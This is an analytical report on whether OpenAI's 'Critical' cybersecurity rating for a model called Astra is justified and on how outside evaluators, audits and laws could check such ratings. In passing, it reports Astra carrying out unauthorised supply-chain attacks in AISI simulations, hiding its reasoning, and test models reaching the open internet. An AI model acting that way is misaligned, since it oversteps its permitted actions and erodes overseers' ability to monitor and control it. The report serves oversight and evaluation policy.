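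Most of the evidence for breadth comes from Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber, where the targets were less protected or Irregular did not report their defences in detail. Whether this evidence counts towards "many" depends on what "hardened" means. If a current release with its normal protections qualifies as hardened, the database and the mobile device probably count along with the browser and the kernel, and other successes on FrontierCyber may count too. If it means what Irregular calls "fully hardened", Irregular's tests provide no examples.

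The word "many" is also a large part of what separates Critical from High. Under OpenAI's looser 2025 description of High, one successful browser attack would not distinguish Astra from a strong model rated High.

The framework does not specify whether **"critical systems"** means software that society depends on or the systems that run power stations, banks and armies. A widely used browser and kernel fit the first meaning. OpenAI has published no test of Astra on industrial controls or financial networks, which would fit the second.

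The browser and kernel exploits also fall short of the self-spreading attack that OpenAI lists among its catastrophic scenarios, because the browser exploit requires a victim to open a file and the kernel exploit requires access to the machine. The database flaw is closer to that scenario, since an attacker could reach a vulnerable server over a network.

OpenAI gave Astra the source code of the browser and the kernel. An attacker would often lack the source code for industrial or banking software, but Astra can sometimes work without it. It found the text-message flaw by working out how the phone's software worked, and it solved nearly all the reverse-engineering challenges in SRE-Bench.

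**"All severity levels".** This phrase probably means that the model can exploit flaws up to the most severe grade. Read literally, it would also require exploits for minor flaws, but a model that can take over a computer would hardly be safer for ignoring those. Astra's published exploits range from changing text messages to taking full control of a machine, and OpenAI also describes a flaw that let anyone read and change arbitrary data in a cloud database without logging in. OpenAI and Irregular have not published severity grades for Astra's zero-days, so readers have to infer how serious they are from short descriptions.

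**"Without human intervention".** The expert-led tests were well designed to check this requirement. Astra worked for 29 hours without research advice and produced an exploit that the specialists could run.

The request to adapt the browser attack was literally a human intervention, but it corrected a problem with the test copy and, as far as OpenAI reports, gave Astra no hints about how to proceed. The specialists would not have needed to make the request if they had supplied the official release from the start. People also chose the targets and prepared the tools, as a real attacker would. The main uncertainty is whether the specialists followed their own rule, which outsiders could check only with the full records of the runs.

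### The second condition

A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when a person supplies only a "high level" goal.

OpenAI counts new zero-days among its examples of novelty, and Astra's attacks used them. This is a generous reading of "novel strategies", because an attacker can exploit an unknown flaw by a familiar method. OpenAI has kept Astra's methods secret, so outside specialists cannot judge whether its attacks on the browser or the kernel were original.

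"End-to-end" is harder to apply. A complete exploit is only part of a complete attack on an organisation. The intruder must also get the file to a victim, avoid detection, move between machines and achieve some final effect. Astra linked many stages in its nine CyScenarioBench successes, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular claims that those scenarios involved hardened targets. The browser and kernel tests did involve hardened targets, but they ended when Astra gained control. No published test of Astra before the rating combined a complete attack with a hardened target.

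The goal Astra received was also fairly specific. OpenAI's specialists named the program to compromise and supplied its code. A high-level goal, such as stealing a company's designs, would leave the model to decide which systems to attack.

The Hugging Face attack in July fits this condition better than anything OpenAI has published about Astra, but Astra took no part in it. AISI announced on 28 September that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that the real target will later install. The simulations show that Astra may choose such an attack without being asked, but not that the attack would succeed against a hardened company.

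### Reactions and later evidence

OpenAI did not withdraw or qualify the rating in the weeks after the release. By 29 September, it had revised the system card's alignment chapter, corrected some health results and added material on other products, but it listed no change to the cyber evidence. The card also includes tests by AISI, but they are in the chapters on alignment and monitorability, so they do not independently check how well Astra can hack.

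Early public reactions mostly dealt with matters other than whether Astra meets the Critical threshold. Among the security executives quoted by TechRadar, James Blake of Cohesity asked who would be liable if an AI system caused a loss, and Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security worried that Astra often hides its reasoning. Both concerns matter for safeguards.

The most relevant later evidence is about GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November and also rated Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it is a version of Astra with extra training in finding and exploiting flaws. Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead called the browser "one of the world’s most hardened and scrutinized codebases", which supports the claim that the model can find serious flaws in hardened software. But the Critical definition requires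 working exploits, and OpenAI's announcement of 81 Firefox flaws does not show that the model built a working exploit for each.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, and CNA reported that 588 of them were for previously unknown flaws. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same testing system. The number of zero-days GPT-6 Cyber exploited is remarkable, but they are all in one kernel, and the threshold requires exploits in many systems.

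A test by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, comes closest to meeting the stricter definition of "critical systems". Dragos put GPT-6 Cyber on the network of a mock power plant with almost no instructions. The model found two zero-days in software that manages protective relays, which cut the power when they detect a fault. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic that trips the circuit breakers. Schneier and Lie had expected models to do worst on such equipment, so the result counts somewhat against their view. But Dragos did not report that the model shut down the plant or that anyone was defending it.

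How much of this applies to Astra depends on what the extra training added. On a test of finding website flaws, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32%, a fairly modest difference. OpenAI warned in September that further training might reveal abilities its tests of Astra had missed, and GPT-6 Cyber is consistent with that warning. However, an outside attacker would have to steal Astra's weights to give it the same training.

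### Which phrases the evidence supports

The verdicts below apply to Astra and to the evidence that OpenAI and Irregular published with its release.

| Condition | Phrase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Functional zero-day exploits" | Supported by both companies' tests |
| First | "Without human intervention" | Supported, if OpenAI's account of the tests is accurate |
| First | "Hardened" | Supported for normal protections, but not for Irregular's "fully hardened" targets |
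| First | "Many" | Rests on judgement about which targets count as hardened |
| First | "All severity levels" | Rests on judgement, without published severity grades |
| First | "Critical systems" | Rests on judgement for browsers and kernels; cannot be assessed for industry or finance |
| Second | "High level desired goal" | Rests on judgement, because the goals named a target |
| Second | "Novel strategies" | Supported only if new zero-days are enough; otherwise cannot be assessed |
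| Second | "End-to-end" attacks on "hardened targets" | Cannot be assessed, because no published test combined the two |

OpenAI therefore has a better case under the first condition. If "hardened" means a current product with its normal protections, and "critical" includes software that most organisations depend on, Astra probably meets the condition. On stricter readings, there is not enough public evidence to confirm the rating, though the evidence does not show that it is wrong. The most useful figures OpenAI could add are how many hardened targets its specialists tried and how many Astra broke. It could publish both without revealing an unfixed flaw.

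## Whether outsiders can check a rating

The number of hardened targets OpenAI's specialists tried would help settle Astra's rating, but only OpenAI has it. Outsiders can look for this kind of evidence by reading what the developer publishes, rerunning public benchmarks, testing the model on private tasks, or examining the decision from inside the company. What they can establish depends mostly on who sets the conditions of the check.

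### Four kinds of check

| Who controls it | Reading the system card | Rerunning public benchmarks | Testing with private tasks | Auditing from inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Developer | The benchmark's makers | Outside tester | Developer, but the auditor may see them all |
| Model version | Developer | Developer, which usually offers only the public product | Developer | Developer, but the auditor can find out which one it tested |
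| Safeguards | Developer | Developer | Developer, which may agree to switch them off | Developer, but the auditor can inspect the settings |
| Computing budget | Developer | Whoever reruns the test | Set by agreement | Developer |
| Time | Developer | Whoever reruns the test, once the model is out | Often limited by the launch date | Set by agreement, possibly months |
| Publication | Developer | Whoever reruns the test | Set by agreement | Set by agreement |

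**Reading the system card** is free and can expose contradictions, such as OpenAI's two accounts of how many flaws Astra used against the operating system. It cannot reveal a failed test that the developer left out. A standard list of items to report would make gaps easier to notice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used such a list, STREAM, to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM covers tests in chemistry and biology. A version for cybersecurity could include the number of targets, the attempts at each, the token limit and any help from people.

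Outsiders can catch a false or careless score by rerunning a public benchmark, but only if they have the same model the developer tested. Most people don't have that version of OpenAI's Astra, because OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the released product's safeguards, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 42.4% of the roughly 870 tasks in ExploitGym. Two fair runs of the same model on that many tasks should differ by less than five percentage points about 95% of the time, so one rerun would expose a large exaggeration. But if an outsider got 10% with the public version, the low score could come entirely from refusals.

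An outside rerun that exactly matched the developer's score would confirm the score but would not show that it supports a Critical rating. If the model had memorised some of the answers, both scores would be inflated.

**Testing with private tasks** largely avoids this problem, because the developer cannot train on tasks it has never seen. It also lets someone else decide what counts as a fair test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. However, it recommends them only "where appropriate", and the developer usually judges when that is. Outsiders also cannot learn from private testing how the developer weighed the results.

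**Auditing from inside** is the only check that could uncover unreported failures, disagreement within OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or a specialist breaking the rules by giving Astra a hint. An auditor has to know where to look for these. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. For a cyber rating, that would include someone who can write browser exploits.

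An inside auditor who sees only the developer's tests could use complete records to confirm that the developer reported the results honestly. But if those tests were easy, the audit would not show how the model performs on harder ones. A thorough check of a rating would therefore combine an inside audit with private tasks.

### Who tested Astra, and for what

Irregular tested Astra privately. It chose the challenges, and OpenAI supplied the model. Irregular said it "worked with OpenAI" and thanked the company for its commitment to testing, but did not disclose who paid for the testing or whether OpenAI could change the report. Since developers are among Irregular's customers, OpenAI may well have paid. Payment would not make the results wrong, and Irregular did publish the unflattering result that Astra failed against fully hardened targets. But readers cannot tell whether Irregular left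 anything out at OpenAI's request.

METR disclosed the terms of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic did not pay for the work. It could review and edit METR's summary, and readers may not know what it changed, but METR approved the final version. The assessment examined whether the model could speed up AI research, so it has no bearing on a cyber rating.

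AISI often measures hacking ability. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it had tested GPT-5.5 on its private tasks and cyber ranges, and stressed that the results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model. For Astra's system card, though, AISI tested what the model tends to do and how easily people can monitor it, not how well it can hack. Its September simulations of supply-chain attacks also mainly tested behaviour. AISI's December results on its Zero Energy range did concern capability, but OpenAI had settled Astra's rating three months earlier.

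The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American models by agreement with their developers. In August, OpenAI promised further tests of Astra with government agencies. When OpenAI summarised its evidence for the Critical rating in September, it named Irregular as the outside tester and credited none of the cyber evidence to CAISI or AISI, though either body may have measured Astra's hacking ability before the release.

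CAISI depends less on a developer when anyone can download the model. In 2025, it tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on hacking and other tasks and compared them with American ones. Because it had downloaded the weights, CAISI could choose the version, the budget and the date, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with Astra.

Even a friendly government can lose access to a model when another government objects. In 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI their models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped UK officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

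Under these arrangements, no outside evaluator appears to have been asked to confirm a rating. Irregular concluded that Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it did not mention the Critical threshold. AISI does not certify models either. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes AISI describing its evaluations as "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about the company's models. An evaluator who supplies such evidence may not have seen the rest of the evidence or agreed with the conclusion.

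### What companies do with outside findings

An outside check has little effect if the developer can ignore it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

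The researchers then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings. Each was based on evidence about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a hazard that the developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

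No such response was found for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include problems that companies fixed, because a company that repaired a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as having given no response. Companies have good reasons not to describe some security repairs. The study covers many kinds of risk, so the rate for cyber findings alone could be higher or lower. Casper had already taken a public position on outside oversight by signing an open letter in September that called for embedded evaluators.

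An evaluator that warns a developer usually cannot tell whether the developer acted on the warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts. The Belfer Center study compares evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, medicines, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond, fix the problem and let someone verify the result. For a cyber rating, such a procedure could require OpenAI to answer in writing if Irregular disputed a claim that Astra could defeat hardened targets.

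### Embedded evaluators and the argument over independence

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. An embedded evaluator has nearly the same access as an employee and stays long enough to watch a model being developed. For a cyber rating, the evaluator could see an early warning, follow the debate about what it meant, and ask the specialists how many targets they had tried.

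Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

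Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so publishing a damaging finding about Claude might hurt a product Accenture helps to sell. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to announce other evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funding.

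On the same day as the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every leading AI company to embed evaluators, and set five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. No AI company may own or govern them, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make their reward depend on what they find.
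- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators must be open about their methods, findings and access. A company may redact a report only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security or intellectual property.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for an unflattering conclusion, and funding should continue after one.
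- Evaluators need the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic looks hard to reconcile with the condition on independence. Anthropic's direct payment is less clearly a breach, because the letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, not all payment by the company. But Accenture could still worry about losing the contract after a critical report, and the letter calls for funding that would continue after one.

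Evaluators' right to publish is also disputed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's evaluators could publish their findings, but that the company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that begins by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong for a cyber report, which may contain instructions for attacking software that nobody has fixed. The signatories would also let a company withhold such material, but only for a time, so that an evaluator could still publish it after the software is fixed.

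Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that working alongside a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators would come to share the staff's outlook and find it harder to criticise them. Moving evaluators between companies might reduce this, though they would need time at each company to learn where to look.

Even a loyal outsider could get a misleading result from the model. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account might see the same caution. Transluce's results do not show whether this would change a hacking score, but a tester could check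 by running some tasks under an ordinary customer's identity.

Critics also question whether the signatories' organisations are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that funds AI safety work among other causes, and have people in common. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was formerly its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Both signed the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

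These ties make agreement between two such organisations weaker evidence that a rating is right, because people with the same funders and training may make the same mistake. They do not show that any finding is wrong. If these evaluators are inclined to see danger in AI, they might confirm a Critical rating too easily but be quick to notice a rating that was too low. Accenture's commercial interest could bias it towards a higher or lower rating, depending on which its client wanted. A company could address both concerns by choosing evaluators with different sources of funding.

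### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inside audit depends on employees who feel free to talk. In early October, three OpenAI safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, revealed that the company had fired them the week before. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking its intellectual property.

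Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.

OpenAI rejected this account in a reply that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. It said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce the details within weeks.

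The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone for that. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right, because OpenAI has not said what the additional breach was, and the researchers may not know or may have reasons to leave something out.

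The dismissals could weaken outside checks, whichever side is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An engineer who doesn't know which answers to an evaluator could end their career is safest saying little, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may share with each evaluator, and by letting evaluators ask for more without putting the employee at risk.

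### Reasons to limit access

Developers have good reasons not to give outsiders full access. The first is that every extra person or computer with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Anyone who copied Astra's weights could remove its refusals and train it further for hacking, as OpenAI did to make GPT-6 Cyber.

An honest tester can also cause an accident, as Irregular and AISI both did when OpenAI models they were testing reached the open internet. Such accidents would probably become more common if dozens of less experienced groups had a model without safeguards. But OpenAI's own test caused the Hugging Face attack, so keeping tests inside the company does not prevent accidents.

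Reports can be dangerous if they describe unfixed flaws. Developers also want to protect commercial secrets, such as how they train a model or how much computing power they used to get a result.

Evaluators also need secrecy, because a developer that sees the private tasks might train on them, perhaps by accident, and the tasks would then lose their value as a test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for protecting the privacy of both sides. This is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can record every request. The developer could agree not to read or keep the records of a test, but the evaluator would have to trust that it complied unless someone audited the computers.

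These are good reasons to vet testers, make them work on site and delay publishing technical details, but not to hide success counts or whether an outside evaluator agreed with the rating.

### What the law requires of a cyber rating

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new advanced model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

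SB 53 does not define High or Critical, and it does not require anyone outside the company to confirm a developer's rating. The cyberattack clause in its definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than OpenAI's High level, because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal directs with a model's help would fit OpenAI's High level but not that clause. The law's damage threshold is lower, though, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

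The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the provision that could matter most to a disputed rating. If a developer knew that a model had broken many hardened systems but told the public it had broken none, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A rating based on a debatable reading of "hardened" would be much harder to challenge, and the law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith.

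California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That would help people check an auditor's background, but a register alone does not require developers to have their ratings audited.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes transparency duties similar to those in SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. An incident report might show that a rating was too low, but only after something had gone wrong.

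The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an outside check. Developers sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess cyber offence as one of four named risks, set their own risk tiers, and report their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also involve independent external evaluators unless an exception applies, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The evaluators don't have to agree with the developer's tier, and most of what the AI Office receives is not made public.

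The White House accord, which the heads of large AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could do this by hiring an auditor who never looks at its cyber rating. In October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but those reports would come only after the fact.

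### A minimal design for a real check

To properly check a rating, an outsider would need at least three things: tasks the developer has not seen, a decision rule that both sides fix beforehand, and the right to publish a disagreement. The example below is for the first condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires working zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems.

The evaluator would set tasks the developer has not seen, using 20 current products that include browsers, operating systems, and some industrial and financial software. Before seeing the list, the developer would fix the version of the model, switch off its safeguards and record a digital fingerprint of the weights, which anyone could later compare with the model the company released. Both sides would write down what "hardened" means, for example the latest official release with all its standard protections on.

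The model would get the same tools and time on every target, with no human help, and the evaluator would keep a complete record of every run. OpenAI gave Astra 41 hours on the browser. At that rate, 20 targets would take about 34 days one after another, or less than two days if the evaluator tested them all at once. The main expenses would be computing and the experts needed to check the exploits.

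**A rule fixed beforehand.** The two sides would have to turn "many" into a number before seeing any results. They might agree on this rule:

| Targets broken, out of 20 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | The model meets the condition |
| 1 to 4 | The evaluator cannot rule it out, and Critical safeguards apply |
| 0 | The test provides no evidence that the model meets it |

A model that could break 40% of such systems would reach five successes about 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for a model that could break only 10%. A model that could break 25% would reach five about 59% of the time, so the rule needs a middle category for uncertain cases. These figures assume that the targets are a random sample and that success on one does not make success on another more likely. Five is only an example, and a stricter or looser reading of "many" would change it.

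A model with zero successes could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. No test can set an upper limit on a model's ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues.

Somebody must therefore decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that current practice lets companies continue until an outsider can show that a model is dangerous. Under the rule above, a single success would require Critical safeguards, and a developer that wanted lighter ones would have to produce better evidence. But some models well below the threshold would face expensive restrictions, because a model that could break only 5% of targets would still have about a 64% chance of breaking at least one of the 20.

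**A right to publish disagreement.** By an agreed date, the evaluator would publish its conclusion, how many targets the model tried and how many it broke, the limits on the evaluator's access, and any difference from the developer's rating. The developer could correct factual errors and delay details of unfixed flaws until a set date, but not the conclusion. The evaluator would receive a fixed fee in advance or be funded by someone other than the developer, and would disclose any other business with the developer. The developer would have to respond publicly to any disagreement by a set deadline, so that findings could not disappear, as many in the Belfer study seem to have done.

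Parts of this design already exist. Irregular used its own challenges on Astra, and METR had the final say over its summary of Claude Opus 5.5. If OpenAI and Irregular had also agreed on a definition and a rule, Irregular's remark about "fully hardened targets" would have come with a count and a plain answer on whether Astra met the threshold.
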